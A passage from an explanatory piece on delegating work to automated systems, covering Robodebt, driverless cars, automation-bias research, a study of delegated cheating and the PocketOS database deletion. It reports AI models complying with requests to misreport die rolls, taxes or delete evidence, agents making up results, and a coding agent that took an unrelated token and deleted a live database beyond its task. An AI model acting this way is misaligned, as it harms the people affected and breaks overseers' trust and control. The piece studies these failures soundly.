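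In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the settlement, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government will pay up to A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs, on top of the earlier A$112 million. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

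Most claimants in the Robodebt settlement can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or submit evidence of larger losses. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The last payments are due in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments let independent experts examine the business rules behind automated decisions. An outsider with the rule could have worked through an example like the one above in a few minutes. But officials already knew about the problem, so publishing the rule would have helped mainly by making the problem harder to conceal.

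### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan had already made a similar mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide automatically whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS could spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks, which made someone who had lost a job halfway through the quarter appear to be hiding earnings.

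The system sent these people a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't reply. The penalty was up to four times the supposed overpayment. Michigan's rule was even cruder than Australia's, because fraud depends on intent, which a wage figure can't show.

The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made with no human involvement, and found that 93% were wrong. Staff had played some part in about 31,000 other cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the staff helped. But 44% is still a very bad error rate for fraud findings, so adding a person to the process clearly wasn't enough.

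### A wrong program and a wrong rule

Knight made its mistake in deployment. Its programmers had written a correct rule for the new orders, and seven servers followed it, but the eighth was running the wrong program. Anyone who compared the trades with the customers' orders could see that something had gone wrong, even without knowing why.

Robodebt's designers chose the wrong rule. It used average income to estimate what people earned each fortnight, which was unreliable for anyone with irregular work. The online system also had ordinary bugs, such as counting some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. But fixing every bug and checking every server would still have left the woman in the example with the same false debt of A$2,275. To find the error, someone had to compare the debt with her payslips or check whether the rule was lawful.

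The two organisations also had very different incentives to find their mistakes. Knight was losing about $10 million of its own money a minute. The government counted Robodebt's false debts as savings in its budget, and the people billed for those debts had to prove that they were wrong.

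## Driverless taxis and driver assistance

A taxi ride is easy to specify. The passenger names an address, and the car should get there without hitting anything or breaking the law. But nobody can list everything the car might encounter on the way, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer directing traffic by hand. The robot vacuum has the same problem, but a car is heavy and fast enough to kill people.

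Engineers have dealt with this in two ways. One is to limit where and when the system drives, and let it drive alone within those limits. The other is to let it drive almost anywhere and rely on a person in the driver's seat to correct its mistakes.

### Domains and levels

A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. The domain may specify a geographic area, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. It limits the task but does not make the instruction more precise, since "take me to the airport" is the same request whatever the weather.

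The engineering body SAE International uses the term in its standard J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels:

- **Level 0:** The person drives, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- **Level 1:** The car either steers or controls its speed.
- **Level 2:** The car does both, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to correct it.
- **Level 3:** The car drives itself within its domain. The driver can look away but must take over when the car requests it.
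- **Level 4:** The car drives itself within its domain and makes its own safe stop if it can't continue.
- **Level 5:** The car drives itself wherever a person could.

The levels of driving automation describe what the driver and the system are each responsible for, and a higher level doesn't mean better driving. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace with nobody aboard can be Level 4, while a car that can drive in city traffic may be only Level 2.

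Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, classes its system as Level 4. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2, despite their names. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the only Level 3 system available to American consumers is Mercedes's, which may operate only on certain roads in California and Nevada.

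Tesla also put a small number of driverless Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial use in Austin, Texas, in September 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. NHTSA's findings about Tesla's supervised systems, described below, don't cover the Cybercab.

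### Reaching the edge of the domain

A Level 4 taxi can't hand the wheel to its passenger when conditions move outside its domain. In outline, the company and the car have four lines of defence:

1. The company refuses trips outside the area and withdraws cars before bad weather arrives.
2. If conditions change during a trip, the car's software has to detect the change.
3. The car slows down, takes another route or sends a question to a *remote assistant*, a person who gives it information or advice from a distance.
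4. If it still can't continue, it stops in the safest place it can reach, and staff help it from there. J3016 calls this stopped state a *minimal risk condition*.

The second step is difficult because a road inside an approved area can flood. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could make a car slow down for standing water on a faster road and then drive into it (NHTSA, 2026).

Stopping isn't always harmless either. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic when a large power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights in December 2025. One stationary taxi is usually only a nuisance, but a power cut can stop many at once, and together they may block an ambulance that could have got past any one of them.

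### Waymo's crash record

The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison of driverless and human crash rates is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January 2025, and compares Waymo's crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes, matched by vehicle type, road type and location.

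The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with a reported injury than human drivers did, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 87% to 99%. It had 91% fewer that set off an airbag, with an interval of 76% to 98%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

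Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. The main types were:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
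| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. That probably explains why the reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, since a taxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

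Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and the reduction would be 74%. Crashes that set off an airbag also show an 82% reduction, with no adjustment, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the estimate.

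Waymo reports 95% fewer fatal or serious-injury crashes than expected for human drivers, a reduction of 55. These figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. The usual 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The mileage is still too small to say much about deaths alone, because at the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance.

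The average human driver is also a fairly low benchmark, because the average includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an analysis by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. No comparable figures exist for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

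Outsiders can check much of this, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes and publishes the reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) used them to compare the mix of crash types for every driverless operator with the mix for human drivers. Without mileage data, this method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often. Like Waymo's analysis, the paper found that junction and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers.

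### What the regulator found about supervised driving

NHTSA's largest completed investigation of a supervised system concerned Tesla's Autopilot. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes.

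Many of these drivers had time to react. For 109 crashes, the investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten in 19 of those. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

The drivers had satisfied Autopilot's checks on their attention, which means the checks were too weak. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla recalled the software in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings.

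Tesla's FSD depends on cameras, which sun glare, fog and dust can blind. It is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which investigators found signs that it hadn't done so properly. In the crashes they reviewed, the system gave no warning until immediately before impact, if it gave one at all. Tesla concluded that an improved detector might have made a difference in three of the nine.

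NHTSA upgraded that investigation, which covers about 2.4 million cars, in March 2026. The agency was still requesting data in July (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026), so it had not yet reached a final finding.

In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into cars that broke traffic laws. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025). In six of the crashes, a Tesla had driven through a red light.

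In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson found federal records of three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) was reportedly on (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). The records are heavily redacted, and a report that the system was on doesn't establish that it caused the crash.

### Why the two records don't compare

Waymo's 82% reduction and Tesla's nine crashes don't show which cars are safer. Waymo's figure is a rate calculated over all its driverless miles, while NHTSA's figures are counts of crashes that its investigators selected because something seemed to have gone wrong. Nine crashes might be a lot or very few, depending on how far people drove with FSD on in poor visibility.

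The companies also detect crashes differently. Waymo owns its cars and has to report even minor contact that causes damage. Tesla mostly receives automatic crash data only when an airbag or a similar device fires, and NHTSA notes that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. The agency believes that gaps in Tesla's internal data may have led the company to under-report crashes in poor visibility.

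Even complete counts would measure different things. A Tesla's record reflects both the software and the driver. If FSD is about to crash and the driver grabs the wheel in time, the data show no crash. Owners also decide when to switch the system on, perhaps mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. A fair comparison would need Tesla's miles by type of road, crashes counted by the same rule, and a record of how often drivers had to step in.

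### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologists described the Autopilot drivers' problem long before Autopilot existed. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) considered chemical plant operators and pilots. Designers automate the parts of a job they can specify, which tend to be the easy ones. The person keeps the parts the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine in case it fails. Bainbridge argued that this makes the person worse at both the remaining work and the monitoring.

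The first difficulty is sustaining attention. Bainbridge cited research from the 1940s and 1950s in which even motivated people couldn't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it.

Second, people's skills fade when they don't use them, yet the machine hands over control when something unusual has happened and they need more skill than normal.

A person who takes over from an automated system needs to know what is going on. Plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a driver may have three seconds. Researchers now call the loss of awareness and readiness the *out-of-the-loop problem*.

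Better automation can make the person's job harder. A driver who has to correct the car every ten miles stays alert and gets plenty of practice, but if the car needs correcting only every 10,000 miles, many drivers will get to practise about once a year. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, but a Tesla owner needs only an ordinary licence.

### What the experiments show

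In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that pointed out events. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% of responses followed it, although reliable gauges contradicted it. This tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking is called *automation bias*. Users of AI agents can become similarly careless when they have to approve one request after another.

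Making drivers look at the road isn't enough to solve the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had people drive on a test track with a very reliable assistance system that still needed supervision. After about half an hour, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the obstacle while looking at it, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. They had expected the car to avoid it. Victor later joined Waymo and is a co-author of its crash comparison.

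*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine operation and had somewhat less work, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once a system chose what to do as well as analysing information. A Level 2 car goes well beyond this because it also controls the steering and speed. The analysis compared results by their statistical significance, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

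Most of those experiments used simplified tasks, and trained professionals may do better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and didn't find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study hadn't properly tested what happens when automation fails. That dispute matters less for driving, because ordinary motorists have far less training than nuclear operators.

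The evidence on lost practice is more mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and progressively took away the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them, but they had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments. In medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could account for some of that fall.

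### Removing the handover

A well-chosen domain avoids most of the risk of handing control back to a person. If the car can handle everything in its domain or stop safely, nobody has to wake up and take the wheel at 70 miles an hour. The car is given whole trips of a limited kind instead of part of every trip, which is a different choice of *function allocation*, or which parts of a job go to the machine.

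A driverless taxi has to handle every situation within its operating domain correctly, and some of Waymo's cars mishandled school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus but then drove on while the signals were still active.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a conflict between two sensible aims. Waymo had designed its cars to wait for school buses and to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then wrongly calculated that they were in a bus's way, and moved. The feature for keeping out of the way had existed before the release without causing this problem, just as Knight's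 old code had been on its servers without causing harm.

The release put the same fault in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo identified the fault in October and had installed a fix in all of them by 17 November. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The correction didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. It prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the human drivers on that road did no better.

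In this case the car had stopped correctly, and a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. A defined operating domain removes the split-second handover, but part of Bainbridge's problem remains while cars still depend on remote assistants. The assistant had to judge one moment of a trip without having followed the rest. But the car was stationary, so a slower and more careful answer would only have delayed the trip.

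In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### The cost in coverage

A simpler remedy was to stop running the taxis during school pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo received a request to do this after 19 incidents, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, followed it up in an email to the company. Shrinking the domain in this way would have worked whatever the cause of the fault. If it meant four hours on each of 180 school days, it would have removed about 8% of the hours in a year, though many people want a taxi at those times.

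Waymo did shrink its domain for other faults. It tightened its weather limits while it worked on the flooding problem. According to NHTSA, when Waymo found that its cars might enter closed roadworks on a freeway and continue at speed, it restricted freeway driving until it had a fix. A company that owns its cars can impose such limits quickly, but passengers lose the service in the meantime.

Waymo's December 2025 recall covered about 3,000 cars, and its crash comparison covers five metropolitan areas with little snow. NHTSA's visibility investigation alone covers about 2.4 million Teslas, whose owners can use FSD on most roads in the country. A driver in a Minnesota snowstorm can't use a Waymo but could switch on FSD in weather that might obscure its cameras' view.

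## An experiment: delegating by rule or by goal

Someone who types 25 into a thermostat instead of 20 gets a result they didn't want, as did Knight Capital when it ended up with billions of dollars' worth of shares. But some delegators would gain if the machine did something unethical, and a vague instruction may suit them because they never have to ask for it. Comparing Robodebt with a driverless taxi can't show how much the form of the instruction matters, because the two differ in too many other ways. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people the same task and varied how they delegated it.

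### Ten rolls of a die

The task was a standard test of cheating. A participant sees a die roll, reports a number, and earns money according to the report, whatever the die showed. In this experiment, everyone saw the same ten rolls and earned one US cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four groups:

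- **Reporting in person:** Participants reported the ten rolls themselves.
- **Writing rules:** For each number on the die, participants told a program what to report. To cheat, they had to write something like "if the roll is 1, report 6".
- **Choosing training data:** Participants picked one of three sets of examples for a program to learn from. The reports in one set were accurate, those in another were sometimes too high, and those in the third were all sixes.
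- **Turning a dial:** Participants chose one of seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program then altered reports at random until they added up to a target for that setting.

In all three delegation groups, the programs could change only ten numbers and gain at most 25 cents. The groups differed in how precisely people had to specify the cheating. The table gives the approximate share of people who stayed honest, with 95% confidence intervals.

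| Method | Honest in Study 1 | Honest in Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | 95% (90–98%) | 95% (93–99%) |
| Writing rules | 75% (67–81%) | 75% (67–84%) |
| Choosing training data | 50% (43–60%) | 50% (37–58%) |
| Turning a dial | 15% (8–19%) | 15% (10–25%) |

The researchers hadn't expected the drop from 95% to 75%. Writing a dishonest rule is as plain a lie as typing a false number, so handing the task to a machine seems to make some difference even when the instruction is exact.

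In Study 2, with 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, whichever method they were given. The training data and the dial attracted no more people than the rules, contrary to the researchers' prediction, so there is little sign that people delegated in order to cheat. Those who delegated were about as honest as the people in Study 1, who had no choice about delegating.

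### Why a vague goal might make cheating easier

The researchers think people are reluctant to cheat because they don't like to see themselves as dishonest or to have others see them that way. A vague goal weakens this reluctance by letting people want the cheating without asking for it. It increases their *moral distance* from the act, which is how far removed they feel from something that another person or a machine does for them.

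In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the study's lead authors, says that telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form feels different from telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it. She points out that a record of the instructions wouldn't settle what the person giving them meant, because "maximize my profit" could be an innocent goal or a veiled request to cheat.

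People used other people in this way long before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants could have an agent decide how much money to give away, and tended to choose the agents who gave least. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent by its past die-roll reports, people preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

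With the dial, the researchers counted people as honest only if they chose the "maximize accuracy" end, and 15% did. They counted a setting one notch away, which made the program aim for 39 cents instead of 35, as partial cheating. Anyone who set the dial at random would have landed on the honest end one time in seven, or about 14%, which is close to the observed share. Some of the apparent cheats might therefore just have been careless or confused.

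Confusion is unlikely to explain most of the cheating. A follow-up with 788 people, *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025), used the same dial but showed some participants what the program would report at each setting. These participants tried seven or eight settings on average before choosing, compared with about three for the others, and cheated just as much.

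Changing the labels had a much larger effect. When the ends of the dial were labeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the share choosing the honest end rose from 11% to 30%, and the share choosing the other end fell from 31% to 20%.

Many people seem to have been comfortable knowing what the machine would do as long as nobody called it cheating, and "maximize profit" sounds like a reasonable aim in a paid study. If they had cheated because they could avoid knowing, the preview should have put some of them off.

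But the labels probably aren't the whole explanation either, because 30% is still far below the 75% who stayed honest when they had to write rules. The two experiments used different participants, so this comparison is rough. Engelmann and colleagues also caution that the original methods differ too much to isolate a cause. For example, writing six rules takes more thought than moving a slider.

### Instructions in ordinary language

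People usually tell an AI agent what to do in words, so the next experiment is closer to how they delegate now. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write two sets of instructions for reporting the rolls, one for a chatbot and one for a human agent. They also reported rolls themselves, and afterwards said which number they had wanted the agent to report for each roll.

Participants said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, about the same as in the rule-writing group. The difference between instructions to machines and instructions to people was not statistically significant. People may understate their own dishonesty, and independent readers judged that 40% of the instructions asked for it, which is still less than half the rate for the dial.

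This result complicates the idea that vaguer instructions lead to more cheating. A written instruction can be as vague as "get me a good result", and the researchers had expected ordinary language to make cheating easier to request. Perhaps people are less willing to request it when they have to find their own words than when the dial provides a respectable phrase. The participants had also watched videos of honest and dishonest reporting before writing, which may have made the choice between them harder to ignore. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

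### How people and models responded

The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The people could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money.

People and GPT-4 both followed more than 96% of honest instructions. When the person writing the instructions wanted every roll reported as a six, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases and the human agents in 42%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Many of the people who refused reported the rolls honestly instead. The gap remained when the researchers gave GPT-4 the instructions meant for people and gave people those meant for GPT-4, so it didn't come from how people address a machine.

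Participants wrote 780 instructions, and 110 of them (14%) asked for full cheating. At that rate, about 140 of every 1,000 instructions would ask for it. Human agents would carry out about 59 of those requests and GPT-4 about 130. People who refuse are an informal safeguard, and replacing human agents with GPT-4 would more than double full cheating even if nobody asked for it more often.

Three other models behaved much like GPT-4. In a test using only the instructions meant for machines, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

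### Telling the models not to cheat

The researchers also tried to stop the models with three *guardrails*, in this case short messages against cheating:

- **General:** a reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity.
- **Specific:** a reminder that reporting a die roll inaccurately is dishonest.
- **Prohibitive:** a statement that the model may not misreport die rolls under any circumstances.

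They put each message either in the *system prompt*, which holds a company's standing instructions to the model and is normally hidden from users, or at the end of the user's own instruction. GPT-4 usually stopped complying, regardless of the message or where they put it. For the other three models, cheating remained the most common response in every version except the outright ban at the end of the user's instruction.

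Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because someone would have to write a separate ban for every task. Rahwan adds that a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to forbid it. But the company supplying the tool could add the ban automatically, as the researchers did. That is practical for a well-defined task such as filling in an expenses claim, because the company knows in advance what cheating would look like. It would be much harder for an agent that does whatever its users ask.

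### The tax version

Lying about a die roll has no obvious victim, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so anyone who under-reported kept money from a charity that most participants said they supported.

Both people and models were less willing to cheat here, but all four models still complied with more than 58% of the requests to declare nothing. GPT-4 complied with 61%, and human agents with 26%. The guardrails worked somewhat better than before. All the models except Llama mostly reported honestly when any of the three messages came at the end of the user's instruction.

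This time, people asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines than from human agents. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. That difference would add up to a lot of money across a whole tax system, but it is small compared with the difference between the dial and the rules.

The researchers excluded 257 of the 993 people they recruited because those people gave instructions that made no sense for the task. Most of those excluded had misunderstood the task and, for example, asked the agent to change the tax rate. The results therefore describe people who understood what they were delegating, but people outside a laboratory don't always understand this.

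After trying every method, 74% of participants in both the die-roll and the tax experiments said they would rather do similar tasks themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues suggest always leaving people that option. Doing a short task themselves would take people little time, but they mostly delegate long tasks because they don't have time to do them.

### Small stakes and old models

Nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls. Larger sums would be more tempting, but people would also have more to lose if caught, so the experiment can't predict how many would cheat on a real tax return. Earlier studies did find that the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging and misconduct at school, but that supports the comparison between delegation methods more than it supports any particular rate of cheating.

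The dial also made the conflict between profit and accuracy unusually plain by putting them at opposite ends. The results were similar when the researchers relabelled the ends "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but those labels still mention profit. Many real goals, such as finding a cheaper flight, can be met without deceiving anyone, and in those cases a vague instruction may not serve as an excuse for dishonesty.

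Delegation has made people behave better in some situations. The paper that describes Hamman's experiment also reports its own experiment, in which groups played a game where everyone risks a loss if the group contributes too little. Delegating to artificial agents made the groups more cooperative.

The results for the dial and the rules don't depend on the state of AI, because those experiments used simple programs that the researchers wrote. The results for the language models may be out of date, because the researchers ran the guardrail tests in January 2025 on models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models aren't necessarily easier to restrain, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest.

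*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, predicts that dishonest behaviour will increase as people delegate more to AI, partly because models tend to comply. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these tests on models from 2026, so it is unclear whether they still comply as readily.

The closest experiment is a McGill University test of 16 models, in which a chief executive who had harmed an employee ordered the model to delete the evidence. Twelve models complied at least half the time, and seven of those complied every time, according to gentic.news' *McGill Study* (2026). These results are weak evidence about current models because the article is an AI-generated summary and one of the models it names, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025.

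Köbis and colleagues studied models that cheated because someone wanted them to, but agents also mislead users who haven't asked for anything dishonest. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that 11 agents frequently guessed or made up results for tasks they couldn't complete.

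## AI agents given incomplete instructions

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent was doing a routine job on a test system. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its instructions did not cover what to do if something blocked the job.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

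Most of the details come from Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane founded PocketOS, and he published this post about 30 hours after the deletion, when he still thought that months of data had gone. By his account, this is what happened:

1. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the company's *staging environment*, where developers test changes before customers see them.
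2. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the keys that let one program log in to another.
3. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk, at Railway, the cloud company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
4. To do that it needed a *token*, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
5. It sent Railway a single command. Railway asked for no confirmation, and within nine seconds the live database was gone.

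PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses. Crane says he did not know it could also delete volumes. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so one command destroyed both, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

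PocketOS had given the agent some safety rules, but a list of forbidden actions can be as incomplete as any other instruction. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule that prohibited destructive "git" commands unless the user requested them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code. The agent had sent a deletion request to Railway, which isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover it, although any engineer would have understood the rule's purpose.

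Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. That fits the events, but a language model composes such an explanation afterwards in reply to a question, so it isn't a record of what led to the command.

### How much data came back

Railway confirms in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume. Crane is the only source for the credential problem, the nine seconds and the token's original purpose. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic seems to have commented by the time Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

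Press reports disagree about the damage. Techzine wrote that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the past few months of data, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* (2026) described significant gaps. Both match Crane's first post, which he wrote before Railway had recovered anything. He later announced that the data was back. Good Morning America (2026) quotes him as saying that recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive got involved, which the chief executive confirmed. Abdelwahab states that the customer has "all their data". Railway has an interest in saying so, but the customer, which had publicly blamed Railway, also confirmed the recovery. The harm was therefore probably a weekend of disruption rather than permanent data loss.

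The data survived because Railway keeps off-site copies in case of a fire or hardware failure, but customers couldn't count on getting those copies. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost a volume and asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum. An employee replied that when a program deleted a volume, the deletion was immediate and permanent, but someone who deleted one on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave deletions by programs, including agents, the same 48-hour window.

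Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access. Abdelwahab replied that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that this choice wasn't obvious when creating one. A token that worked only in staging couldn't have been used to delete the database. But the restrictions he describes for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, not what it can do there. If PocketOS needed a token to change web addresses on its live service, even the narrowest one might also have allowed the live volume to be deleted.

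Darren Guccione, whose company Keeper Security sells access-control software, told ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* that the incident was a failure of access control. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the facts support it. The agent's task was in staging, but the agent had access to everything in the account.

### Making instructions vaguer on purpose

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of an instruction matters by giving agents the same jobs with more and less complete instructions. Their test, UnderSpecBench, appeared in July 2026 and covers 69 kinds of routine technical work, such as deleting an old branch of code, restarting a test service or silencing an alarm. The researchers based each one on a real incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

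For each job they wrote one complete instruction and then swapped phrases to vary three things:

- **Intent:** how clearly the instruction states the action, at four levels.
- **Target:** how precisely it identifies the object, at four levels. The most precise gives a full, unique name, and vaguer ones say something like "the old one", which fits several objects.
- **Stakes:** whether it describes a contained system or a shared, live one where a mistake would spread.

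That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each job and 2,208 instructions in all. The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the wording. The researchers tried five combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agents worked in sealed-off copies of a computer system, and nobody approved their actions. After each run, a program compared the system with its original state. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent had done the intended thing and nothing more.

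Vague targets did the most damage. Among the runs in which an agent acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% with a fully named target to 8.6% with the vaguest. Actions on the wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. The agents did become more hesitant, but only slightly, acting in 59.5% of runs instead of 70.9%. Multiplying these rates together gives the results for an average 100 runs:

| Outcome | Target fully named | Target vaguest |
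|---|---|---|
| Intended action and nothing more | 48 | 5 |
| Wrong object or excessive action | 23 | 54 |
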